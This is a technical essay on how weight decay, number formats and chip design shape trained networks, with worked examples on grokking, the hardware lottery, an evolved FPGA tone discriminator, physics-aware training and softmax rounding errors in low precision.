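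This run used weight decay, whose effect is easiest to see in the one-equation example. Suppose training starts at (4, −2) with a learning rate of 0.1, and weight decay adds 0.005(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss. After ten steps the weights are near (4.96, 0.01), and the network outputs almost exactly 5 on its training example. The pull from the loss has nearly vanished, but weight decay still shrinks the weights. They can shrink without spoiling the fit only by moving along the line of solutions. After 5,000 steps they are near (1.02, 1.98).

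If the true rule has weights (1, 2), the network fits its training example within ten steps but takes thousands more to answer new examples correctly. This is because minimising the loss halves the remaining error at each step, while weight decay moves the weights along the line by only a thousandth of the remaining distance.

The usual explanation of grokking is similar. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma and colleagues, 2023) argues that the memorising solution forms faster but needs larger weights to give equally confident answers. Once both solutions exist in the network, weight decay gradually shifts it towards the one that generalises. The network changes less abruptly than its accuracy on new problems does. Sheppard and colleagues saw faint versions of the final regular patterns in their network well before it could answer new problems, as Nanda and colleagues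 had in the network that learned modular addition.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Sheppard and colleagues cite experiments in which networks grokked without it, and others in which the weights grew during grokking. Networks can grok without weight decay partly because the cross-entropy loss still has a small gradient after the network answers every training problem correctly. That gradient can keep changing the network unless rounding errors reduce it to zero.

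Grokking also limits what the volume account can explain. Even if the generalising solution takes up more volume, the network spent some 78,000 steps away from it, and stopping the run at 10,000 steps would have given the memorising solution. The solution can thus depend on when training stops. It is unclear how much this matters for language models, which don't memorise most of their text.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

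Two networks can also compute almost the same function on every possible input and still differ greatly inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture. Plotting a hidden neuron's activity at every pixel produces a picture for that neuron too.

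The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, from 15 at a time, as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the weights and connections of the networks that drew them. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layers but random weights, and trained it to draw the same skull using 100,000 steps of gradient descent.

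The two pictures look identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's neurons show irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final output. Changing one weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or make an eye wink, whereas changing any single weight in the trained network distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

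Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is "fractured" because the network handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and "entangled" because features that should be independent affect one another. Their ideal is a "unified factored" representation, where the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. For example, a network can compute a V-shaped function as

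k × (max(0, x) + max(0, −x))

Changing k changes the slope on both sides at once. If each side had its own weight, the network could still represent the same V, but nothing would keep the two sides equally steep.

They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple, and the disorder remained in networks that used only ReLUs. The trained network still looked disordered when they checked for less obvious kinds of order, for instance by looking at combinations of neurons instead of single ones.

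The comparison is good evidence that low loss doesn't guarantee an orderly structure, even when one exists within the same architecture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of discovery explains the difference, since the skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls. Gradient descent may not be the cause, because an evolutionary algorithm also produced bloated networks when it worked directly towards Picbreeder images, without people choosing what interested them.

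The original evolved network has far fewer connections than the layered version. When limited to these connections, gradient descent failed to reproduce the skull from all three random starts, and Kumar and colleagues report that it got stuck in local minima. The layered version's extra connections made training succeed, but they also left room for disorder.

It is much less certain whether any of this applies to large models. Each network drew only one picture, and the training data covered every pixel, so no new inputs were left to test generalisation. Kumar and colleagues ask whether a network trained on many skulls would discover that skulls are symmetrical, but they did not test this. Their evidence about language models is indirect. GPT-3 could add pencils and pens but not chickens and ducks, which might mean that it had separate procedures for adding. GPT-4 did not make this mistake,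 but nobody knows whether it had one procedure for everything or just better coverage.

Disorder would matter in practice if it made networks harder to change. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this with the same pictures. They trained each network on part of an image to make a change, such as opening the skull's mouth, and then to undo it. After 30 cycles, they measured the damage to the rest of the image. In four tasks, the damage was smaller for the evolved networks than for the trained ones, but every network did badly when the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks made them forget more, so extra capacity does not always help.

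This isn't an independent test, because Lehman and Stanley also worked on the 2025 paper. The changes in the four tasks came from the evolved networks themselves, which gave those networks an advantage. Lehman and Stanley checked this with two changes made by an image-editing program. The evolved network still forgot less, although not every such change they tried worked equally well.

Stanley and Lehman also took part in Sheppard and colleagues' work on grokking, an attempt to make gradient descent produce more orderly networks. A second network learns to compress the first network's internal activity, and an extra penalty applies to the first when its activity is hard to compress. With weight decay, the fastest version reduced the typical number of steps before grokking by a factor of about 12. Without weight decay, the reduction was more than a hundredfold. These figures exclude the computation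 needed to train the second network. The task and training problems were the same with and without the penalty, so the faster change to a generalising solution came from a preference the researchers added to the loss.

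## How does hardware decide which networks get trained?

People tend to choose architectures that run fast on the chips they have, so a network's structure can suit its hardware before training starts.

Hooker (2020) named this kind of selection in *The Hardware Lottery*. A research idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example of an idea that lost is the deep neural network. By her dates, researchers invented backpropagation in 1963, reinvented it in 1976 and 1988, and combined it with convolutional networks in 1989, yet deep networks still took about three decades to become widely accepted.

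Hooker attributes much of this delay to ordinary processors (CPUs), which handle instructions largely one at a time and fetch every number through a narrow channel to memory. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers developed for video games and animation, can do many simple calculations at once, and training a neural network consists mostly of such calculations. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

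That comparison shows how much hardware affects the cost of training, but earlier researchers also lacked modern initialisation methods and large labelled datasets such as ImageNet. Faster chips were probably necessary for the success of deep learning, but not sufficient.

### Operations per byte

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. According to NVIDIA, its current Rubin GPU can perform 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and move 19.2 trillion bytes per second to or from memory. It can therefore perform about 208 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. A calculation that needs fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle while data is moved.

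Multiplying two n × n matrices produces n² numbers, each of which takes n multiplications and about n additions, so the total is 2n³ operations. The chip has to read two matrices and write one. With two bytes per number, it moves 6n² bytes, which gives

2n³ / 6n² = n/3 operations per byte

To reach 208, n has to be at least 625.

Multiplying an n × n matrix by a single vector takes 2n² operations, and the chip moves slightly more than 2n² bytes because it has to read the whole matrix. That is just under one operation per byte, whatever the size of n, so the chip uses less than 0.5% of its arithmetic capacity at best.

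For n = 4,096, one matrix-vector product takes about 1.7 microseconds, nearly all of it spent reading the matrix. Multiplying the same matrix by 4,096 vectors at once takes about 34 microseconds. The chip does 4,096 times as much work in about 20 times as long, because it can reuse each weight after fetching it.

The threshold for n varies between chips. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the ratio for the older V100, and the H100's ratio can be calculated from its datasheet (NVIDIA, 2023).

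| Chip and number format | Operations per byte | Smallest n that keeps the chip busy |
|---|---|---|
| V100, 16-bit | 139 | 417 |
| H100, 16-bit | 295 | 886 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 208 | 625 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 911 | 1,367 |

NVIDIA describes this comparison as a simplified rule of thumb. It leaves out, for example, the small, fast memory on the chip, where some data can stay between calculations. But the gap between one operation per byte and several hundred is so large that the rule still predicts which architectures will be slow.

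Networks also influence chip design. The analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's matrix units only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and infers that the company expects most work to move to those formats. Hooker points out that a chip makes economic sense only if it stays in use for more than about three years, so designers favour operations that are already common. Each new generation of chips therefore makes it harder for an unusual architecture to compete.

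### Why recurrent networks lost

Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. At each step it multiplies this list by a weight matrix and combines the result with the next token. The memory after the tenth token depends on the memory after the ninth, so the network can't process the two tokens at the same time.

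A transformer has no such chain within a layer. The whole text is available during training, so the layer can process all the tokens together as the rows of one large matrix. Attention also consists mainly of matrix products, which compare each token with the tokens before it.

Suppose a text has 4,096 tokens and each layer multiplies every token's list by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. By the calculation above, the transformer takes about 34 microseconds to do this. The recurrent network performs the same number of operations, but in 4,096 separate matrix-vector products, which take about 7.2 milliseconds, roughly 200 times as long.

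A recurrent network can recover much of this by processing many texts at once. In this example, about 232 texts would keep a Rubin GPU busy. But large training runs use thousands of chips. If each of 2,048 chips handled its own 232 texts, each weight update would use nearly two billion tokens. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would allow only about 150 updates.

Joshi (2025) recalls in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* that transformers were developed partly because recurrent networks were inefficient to train on Google's large internal translation datasets.

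Transformers lose this advantage when they generate text, because each new token depends on the one before. The calculation is then mostly matrix-vector products again. A transformer therefore suits the GPU much better during training than during use, and many newer designs are meant to reduce that difference.

### Graphs and scattered connections

The same arithmetic puts networks with few connections at a disadvantage. A graph neural network handles data made of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule. It keeps a list of numbers for each item, or node, and updates that list by combining the lists of the node's neighbours. Joshi shows that a transformer does the same on a graph where every token is linked to every other.

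A graph of 1,000 nodes with ten neighbours each requires 10,000 messages, compared with a million for a fully connected graph, so the sparse network does 1% of the work. But it has to look up each node's neighbours and fetch their lists from scattered places in memory, and it may do only about one operation per byte. If the dense network keeps a Rubin GPU fully busy, it finishes in about half the time the sparse network takes, despite doing 100 times as much arithmetic. With 10,000 nodes, the dense network does 1,000 times as much arithmetic and takes about five times as long.

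These figures are idealised, but they agree with Joshi's account. He describes graph networks as orders of magnitude slower to train on current hardware at typical sizes, except when the graphs are very sparse or have billions of nodes.

Scattered zeros in an ordinary weight matrix cause the same trouble, so removing individual weights often saves little time. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017, ran into a related problem because they use unusual operations to determine which groups of neurons pass signals to each other. Hooker reports that these operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication.

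### Layer sizes that suit the chip

Hardware also affects small details of successful architectures. A GPU cuts the output of a matrix multiplication into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one of its processors. NVIDIA's A100 has 108 of these processors. In one of the company's examples, an output with 2,304 rows and 1,536 columns makes exactly 108 tiles. Adding eight columns makes 117 tiles, so the GPU needs a second round to process the remaining nine, and the calculation takes about twice as long.

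Anthony, Hatef and colleagues (2024), in *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware*, measured how a transformer's shape affects its speed on GPUs. An attention layer divides each token's list of numbers among several heads, which compare tokens separately. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 has lists of 2,560 numbers and 32 heads, so each head gets 80 numbers, but the A100 GPU works best when each head gets a multiple of 64. Changing the number of heads made the model 18% faster with about the same number of parameters. At least five other families of models had copied the slower shape.

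Anthony and colleagues found that a better shape could make the models they tested up to 39% faster. They also cite a report by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that a small language model ran 25% faster after he increased its vocabulary from 50,257 entries to 50,304, a multiple of 64.

Some developers had already taken hardware into account when choosing layer sizes. The usual recommendation for the type of layer Llama 2 uses is to make the hidden part 8/3 times as wide as the input. For an input of 4,096 numbers, that gives about 10,923, but the 7-billion-parameter model uses 11,008, a multiple of 256. When Anthony and colleagues tested sizes in that range, 11,008 was among the fastest.

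It is less clear how freely developers can change these shapes without making a model worse. Anthony and colleagues point to the Pythia family, where the model with a billion parameters generates text faster than the one with 410 million. The larger model is wider but has fewer layers and heads, and its test loss is in line with the rest of the family. They also warn that using fewer heads may lower accuracy.

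### Networks designed around the chip

Hardware influenced much larger design decisions at the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The developers trained this model on 2,048 GPUs and aligned each decision about it with the limits of the hardware.

One design decision in DeepSeek-V3 reduced the memory that attention needs. While generating text, a transformer stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them. It reads them all again for each new token. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values of all the attention heads in a layer into one shorter list. It stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is about 7 gigabytes compared with 52.

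DeepSeek-V3 also uses a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many subnetworks and sends each token to only a few of them. As a result, 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes 250 billion operations per token, about a tenth of the number for the dense Llama model. This kind of sparsity suits GPUs because each expert is an ordinary dense matrix calculation.

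However, the experts are on different chips, so the connections between the chips limit how fast the model can generate text. In an idealised calculation, Zhao and colleagues found that a common type of connection would allow at most 67 tokens per second for each user. A much faster connection would raise this limit to about 1,200.

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025) redesigned attention in *Native Sparse Attention*. Each token attends to compressed summaries of earlier blocks of text, the full contents of the most relevant blocks, and a window of recent tokens. The design uses whole blocks because GPUs read neighbouring data much faster than scattered data. Heads that share one store of data also have to use the same blocks, because if 16 heads each used 512 different tokens, the chip might have to load 8,192.

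Yuan and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens. On average it did slightly better than a model with full attention, and it was much faster on texts of 64,000 tokens. This may be partly because the restriction suits language as well as the chip, since neighbouring tokens often have similar relevance.

More recent work suggests that sparse attention may not need to select tokens in blocks to run faster. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) timed attention to individually selected tokens on an H100, including the time needed to select them. This attention was about as fast as full attention when using half the tokens and 4.17 times as fast when using a hundredth of them, far below the theoretical hundredfold speedup.

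DeepSeek's later V4-Flash uses selection in some layers and compression in others. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 of its 41 global attention layers select the 512 most relevant entries, and the other 20 read a store compressed by a factor of 128. For a text of 131,072 tokens, that store has 1,024 entries.

### Selection by people and by the gradient

All these examples support the claim that successful architectures suit their hardware, but none of them shows that training produces the match. Gradient descent doesn't change the architecture, so the slow head size of 80 in GPT-3's smaller version persisted through several families of models until people measured its speed and changed it.

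The ordinary loss doesn't reward speed either, even when the same weights allow a faster calculation. The two-weight network can compute its output as a(bx) or as (ab)x. The order makes little difference with single numbers, but with large matrices one order can take far less computation than the other. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an attention layer that uses this freedom. DeepSeek's engineers chose to run it in one mode for training and for reading a prompt, and in another for generating text.

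Training adapts the weights to whatever architecture people choose. Yuan and colleagues argue that imposing sparse attention on a trained model can damage it, whereas a model trained with sparse attention from the start can learn to work within the restriction. Hardware therefore affects the weights indirectly when designers choose a restriction to suit it, but gradient descent would adapt the weights in the same way whatever the designers' reason.

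The pressure on designers comes mainly from their budgets, and the corrected scaling law gives a rough idea of its strength. If another architecture ran at a tenth of the speed, the budget for the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would cover only 140 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, and the loss would be about 0.10 higher. The slower architecture would have to achieve a loss that much lower on equal data to match the faster one. By the same formula, running a model 1.18 times as fast lowers the loss by only about 0.004, which may help to explain why the slow GPT-3 shape stayed in use so long.

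### Would transformers have won anyway?

Transformers may also have become dominant because they are better. A recurrent network has to compress all earlier input into a memory of fixed size, a limit that faster hardware would not remove. A transformer can access any earlier token directly. Joshi also cites evidence that transformers trained on enough data can learn patterns that designers build into graph networks, such as the importance of nearby items. But learning such patterns takes a lot of computation, so this advantage partly depends on hardware that can train transformers efficiently.

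Seol (2026) takes the opposite view in *The Giant Hippocampus*, arguing that convenience explains nearly everything. GPU economics made the transformer the easiest choice, he says, and researchers mistook this for a discovery about intelligence. To support more specialised designs, he notes that convolutional networks learned to recognise images from much less data than later architectures needed.

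Convolutional networks, like transformers, run well on GPUs, because software can turn convolutions into matrix multiplications. The hardware lottery therefore doesn't easily explain why transformers have replaced them in many image tasks. It is a much better explanation for the decline of recurrent networks, whose design makes them considerably slower to train than transformers.

How developers have dealt with slow text generation also suggests that transformers have real merits. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens would reduce memory traffic, but Zhao and colleagues note that it harms reasoning over long texts. Developers have spent years making attention more efficient while trying to preserve access to the whole text, which they would have little reason to do if only speed mattered.

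Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Training two architectures on equal amounts of data can remove the direct effect of speed, but researchers have put far more effort into improving the architecture that current chips favour.

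## Can training fit a network to the physical machine it runs on?

People choose architectures that suit their chips, but a search procedure can also fit a design to a machine directly if it measures how the machine actually behaves. A striking example is an electronic circuit from the 1990s.

### A circuit evolved on a real chip

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a 10 × 10 corner of a chip with wiring and logic functions that software can change. Each cell could compute a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours, and 1,800 bits specified the configuration of all 100 cells.

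The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but the circuit had none. Each cell passes on a signal within 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

A genetic algorithm searched for a configuration, starting with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string onto the chip and played ten half-second tones. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two frequencies. The algorithm copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made 49 others from high-scoring parents, usually by combining two of them and always with a small chance of flipping each bit. Each measurement took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

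Like gradient descent on parity, the search needed a score that rewarded partial progress. Earlier experiments had failed when the score recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1. With a first version of the voltage score, the search got stuck in a local optimum where the circuit merely connected its input to its output. Thompson had to recalibrate the score so that such circuits scored zero.

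By about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. To find out which cells mattered, he held as many as he could at constant values without changing the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. In one case it failed badly, although no neighbouring cell used the result he had fixed. He suggests that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a circuit diagram.

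The circuit's performance depended on its location on the chip and the chip's temperature. When Thompson loaded the best configuration onto another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. He suspected that the circuit might also rely on properties specific to that chip, but he did not report testing it on a second one. The circuit worked throughout the temperature range of about 10°C that occurred during evolution. It became unreliable when a light bulb warmed the chip to 43°C and when cool evening air from the open laboratory windows lowered it to 23.5°C.

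This is strong evidence that a search can exploit the physics of one machine. But the search used evolution rather than gradient descent, and it needed about 250,000 measurements to set 1,800 bits. The same method would be far too slow to set billions of weights.

The score didn't reward small circuits either. Thompson suggests an indirect reason why so few cells mattered. A mutation in an unused cell does no harm, so a circuit that relies on fewer cells is more likely to survive copying. Gradient descent doesn't copy networks with random errors, so this reason doesn't apply to it.

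### Nonlinear computation from rounding

Digital chips leave less room for such effects, because engineers design them to give the same results despite small physical differences. But their arithmetic differs from exact mathematics. In OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), a network without activation functions uses this difference to compute nonlinear functions.

The standard 32-bit format stores a number as a fraction and an exponent. The smallest positive number it can store at full precision is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Computers can use a special kind of number to fill the gap between this and zero, but the software in the experiment had switched that off for most operations, so any smaller result became exactly zero. This is called underflow. If s is the smallest number, then

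(2.5s − 1.6s) + s = 0 + s = s

2.5s + (−1.6s + s) = 2.5s + 0 = 2.5s

The exact answer to both is 1.9s. At this scale, a network that only multiplies and adds no longer computes a linear function.

The network had two hidden layers of 512 units and classified the MNIST digits. Backpropagation reached 94% accuracy on the training images and 92% on new ones. A method called evolution strategies, with the signals scaled down to around 10⁻³⁸, reached over 99% on the training images and 96.7% on new ones.

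Evolution strategies estimate the gradient by making small random changes to the weights, running the network and comparing the results. Suppose the machine turns a signal of 0.95s into 0. Raising the signal by 0.1s gives 1.05s, and lowering it by 0.1s still gives 0, so the estimated slope is 1.05s/0.2s = 5.25, which reflects the jump at s.

Backpropagation differentiates the formula rather than comparing results in this way. In the formula, the output equals the signal, so the slope is 1 everywhere. OpenAI concludes that exploiting underflow using backpropagation would be difficult or impossible.

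Someone also had to scale the signals into this range for the experiment to work. Signals in an ordinary network are many orders of magnitude larger, so the effect would be unlikely to arise in standard training, even with a method that could exploit it.

### Putting a physical device in the training loop

Backpropagation can fit a network to a physical device if the device takes part in training. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022), in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, call their method physics-aware training:

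1. The device receives an example together with the current parameters, and produces an output.
2. A computer compares the measured output with the desired one.
3. A digital model of the device estimates how each parameter affects the output, which gives the gradient.
4. The computer adjusts the parameters, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a device has one parameter θ and should output 1. The model predicts an output of θ, but the real output is 0.8θ + 0.1. Training entirely in simulation ends at θ = 1, where the device outputs 0.9. Physics-aware training continues from there because it uses the measured error, which is −0.1. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.5, the next step moves θ to 1.05, where the output is 0.94. Later steps bring θ to 1.125, where the output is 1.

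The model's slope is 1 instead of the true 0.8, but it has the right sign, and training stops only when the measured error is zero. Wright and colleagues explain that with many parameters, the estimated gradient should in principle point less than 90° away from the true one.

Their main device was optical. It encoded the data and parameters in the colours of a laser pulse, sent the pulse through a crystal that mixed those colours, and measured the light that came out. Doing this five times made a five-layer network. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021), gives the network's size as about 250 physical parameters and 10 digital ones.

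The task was to tell seven spoken vowels apart using 12 frequencies from each recording. Physics-aware training reached 93% accuracy. When Wright and colleagues trained the parameters in simulation and transferred them to the device, accuracy never exceeded about 40%. The simulation's typical error was only 1–2% for each number in the output, but errors in one layer became errors in the next layer's input, and they grew as training went on.

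The 93% result is more impressive when compared with simulation than on its own, because each test set had only 49 recordings and a linear model can solve this task almost perfectly.

They also trained three devices to classify MNIST digits. A vibrating metal plate reached 87%, about as good as a linear classifier. When they removed the plate's contribution and trained only the digital scaling around it, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing, so the plate was performing most of the classification. A circuit containing a transistor reached 93%. Digital layers combined with the optical device reached 97%, compared with about 90% for the digital layers alone.

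The parameters in these experiments adapted to the physics of each device, including its noise and imperfections, but the loss measured accuracy, not energy use. Wright and colleagues hope that such devices will be faster and use less energy than digital chips. Those gains would come from choosing a suitable device. They expect any savings only when the trained network is in use, because training still needs a digital model.

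### Training without a digital model

Other groups have tried to train networks without the model. *Physical deep learning with biologically inspired training method* (Nakajima, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) adapts direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error to each layer through fixed random weights instead of calculating the gradient.

*Gradient descent in materia through homodyne gradient extraction* (2025) takes the gradient from the device itself. The underlying idea is to make a parameter oscillate slightly. If the output is f(θ), then for a small oscillation of size ε,

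f(θ + ε sin ωt) ≈ f(θ) + ε f′(θ) sin ωt

When a parameter oscillates with a small amplitude ε, the part of the output that oscillates at the same frequency has an amplitude of ε times the output's slope with respect to that parameter. Measuring that amplitude therefore gives the slope without a formula for the device. If each parameter oscillates at its own frequency, one measurement can yield many slopes.

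Training can also leave a trace that researchers can measure without knowing the task. *Physical Networks Become What They Learn* (Stern, Guzman and colleagues, 2025) studies a network of electrical resistors. The voltages settle at values that minimise the power the network dissipates, and training adjusts the resistors so that these voltages give the right answer.

In one example, the voltage difference between two output points had to equal the difference between two input points. Training divided the network into high-voltage and low-voltage regions, separated by a line of poorly conducting resistors. Stern and colleagues showed that, after training, the voltage pattern that small disturbances produce most easily indicates which resistors matter most for the task. This is clearest when the network has learned only one task.

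The task and the physics thus shaped the structure together, but they did not determine it completely, because many other resistor settings would also have solved the task.

### Training for rounded weights

Quantisation-aware training is a common version of this approach. It prepares a network for a chip that stores its weights with few bits. Wright and colleagues, whose method it inspired, describe it as rounding the weights and activations in the forward pass, but storing them at full precision and running the backward pass at full precision too.

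Suppose a network adds up three weights and should output 1, but the chip it runs on needs whole-number weights. If the weights start at 0.12, 0 and 0, ordinary training with half the squared error as the loss raises them equally, to about 0.41, 0.29 and 0.29. All three then round to 0, so the chip outputs 0.

Quantisation-aware training uses the rounded weights to compute the output. At first these are all 0, so the error is −1. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step adds 0.05 to every stored weight. After eight steps the stored weights are 0.52, 0.40 and 0.40. These round to 1, 0 and 0, so the output is 1 and training stops.

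The backward pass in this example computes the gradient as if the weights weren't rounded. A tiny change to 0.12 leaves the rounded weight at 0, so the true slope is zero and training with it would never change the weights. But ignoring the rounding can cause problems. If all three weights had started at 0, they would have passed ½ together, and the output would have kept jumping between 0 and 3.

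### When rounding stops a network from learning

Rounding can also introduce errors into the calculated loss and its gradient. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that these errors can prevent grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only later improves on new ones.

A classifier gives each possible answer a score. An operation called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by their sum. Suppose there are two answers and the correct one's score is 17 higher. The cross-entropy loss is

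ln(1 + e⁻¹⁷) ≈ 0.000000041

In the 32-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012. The sum 1 + 0.000000041 is closer to 1 than to that number, so the computer rounds it to 1, and the loss becomes ln(1) = 0. With a gap of 16, e⁻¹⁶ (about 0.00000011) replaces e⁻¹⁷, and the sum rounds up to the next number.

The gradient has the same problem. The slope for the correct answer's score is that answer's probability minus 1, which the computer now calculates as 1 − 1 = 0. The slope for the wrong answer's score is that answer's probability, 0.000000041, which the computer stores accurately because the numbers it can represent are much closer together near 0 than near 1. Training therefore stops raising the correct answer's score but continues to lower the wrong answer's score.

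*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the gap at which this happens for each of three formats. The last column follows from the gap.

| Format | Gap at which the loss becomes zero | Probability left for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16-bit) | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

If software calculates the loss in BF16, a common number format for training, an example stops contributing properly once the network is about 99.6% sure of the right answer.

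Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers, without weight decay, to add numbers modulo 113. Trained on 40% of all possible sums, it memorised them but did not improve on the rest. With more training data, it began to answer new sums correctly but stopped improving when the loss on many training examples became exactly zero. It stopped earlier when the softmax used 32-bit rather than 64-bit numbers.

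Two further experiments support rounding as the cause. When the researchers set the correct answers' slopes to zero, improvement stopped in much the same way. When they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, networks learned to answer new sums even with the smaller training set and no weight decay.

The gaps grow because larger scores keep lowering the loss even when every answer is already right, as in the classifier with one weight. Plain gradient descent would need a training time of about 24 million to reach a gap of 17 in that classifier. But the Adam optimiser divides each slope by a running average of its recent size, so Adam's steps can stay large while the slopes shrink.

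### Loss spikes from a rounding error

The loss sometimes spikes during long training runs of this kind. Earlier researchers related these spikes to the edge of stability, but *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the same rounding error. When Liu, Cao and colleagues calculated only the loss in 64 bits and kept the weights in 32 bits, the spikes disappeared.

In exact arithmetic, the slopes for all the scores would add up to zero, but rounding upsets this balance and the final layer's weights drift in one direction. Liu and colleagues show that this drift and the signals entering the layer can reinforce each other until both grow exponentially. Eventually the gap for some examples falls below the threshold, and their missing slopes return. By then Adam's running average is tiny, so dividing by it produces a step typically about 50 times as large as the one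 before.

The spikes can help or harm a network's accuracy on new problems. In one task, modular division, accuracy rose with each spike. Barron and colleagues explain that in some networks without weight decay, a spike enlarges the weights, which in effect accidentally lowers the learning rate. In another task, accuracy dropped from 61% to 23% after a spike, while an identical network with corrected arithmetic reached 85%.

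The correction rearranges the formula so that the computer never subtracts two numbers that are almost equal. For the correct answer's slope, with a gap of m, it replaces the left side of

1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1 = −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

with the right side. At m = 17 the denominator still rounds to 1, but the numerator keeps its value, so the slope is about −0.000000041 instead of 0. The mathematical loss is unchanged, and the difference in learning comes only from how the machine evaluates it.

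Rounding can even change a network that training should leave unchanged. Barron and colleagues made an exact copy of a trained network and trained the copy to imitate the original, so the true gradient was zero from the start. In BF16, however, the standard calculation gave gradient values of around 0.001, which Adam amplified until the copy's accuracy fell.

They note that such large gaps and such close copies are uncommon in standard large-scale training. These experiments therefore show that arithmetic can determine whether a small network generalises, but not that it often does so for large ones.

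### Low precision in larger models

Large models have other problems with rounding. In BF16, the spacing between numbers just above 1 is about 0.0078, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1. Doing this 100 times still gives 1 instead of 1.3. This is one reason developers who train in 16 bits usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights.

Errors that all point the same way are especially damaging. Over 10,000 steps, they add up to 10,000 times a single error, while random errors of the same size typically add up to about 100 times, because most of them cancel out.

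Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, found that such a bias caused a failure users had reported for more than two years. When they trained the language model GPT-2 in BF16 with flash attention, a way of computing attention that reduces memory traffic, the loss exploded after several thousand steps. This happened because rounding errors in the second layer's attention repeatedly pushed the weights in nearly the same direction. Computing that layer's attention in the standard way prevented the failure, as did a small change to flash attention that reduced the bias.

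Chips now also offer 4-bit formats, which have only 16 codes to represent every value. In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model and introduced 4-bit arithmetic one stage at a time. The model needed only modestly more text when they used it in the forward pass and for the gradients that travel back through the layers. The main cause of poor training was using it to calculate the gradients of the weights.

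Random rounding, which makes errors more likely to cancel out, did not solve this, but applying a fixed rotation to the numbers before rounding did. Cim and colleagues conclude that adding randomness was not enough because the errors had a regular structure.

Problems of this kind can take a long time to appear. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), which compares recipes for another 4-bit format, found that short tests can reveal catastrophic instability but not whether a method will stay accurate over a long run. The ranking of the recipes settled only after the models had been trained on enough text. The recipe chosen for the full runs closed only part of the gap to BF16.

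### What has to affect the loss

Training can adapt a network to a machine when the machine's real behaviour affects the measured loss and the gradient shows, at least roughly, how to adjust the network. Physics-aware and quantisation-aware training meet both conditions. In the experiment with underflow, the machine's behaviour affected the loss, but only evolution strategies gave gradient estimates that reflected it.

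Ordinary training also computes its loss on a real chip, so the weights can partly compensate for rounding in the forward pass. But rounding in the backward pass changes the direction of each step without changing the network's output, so the loss does not penalise it. In the examples above, researchers had to find the error and change the arithmetic themselves.

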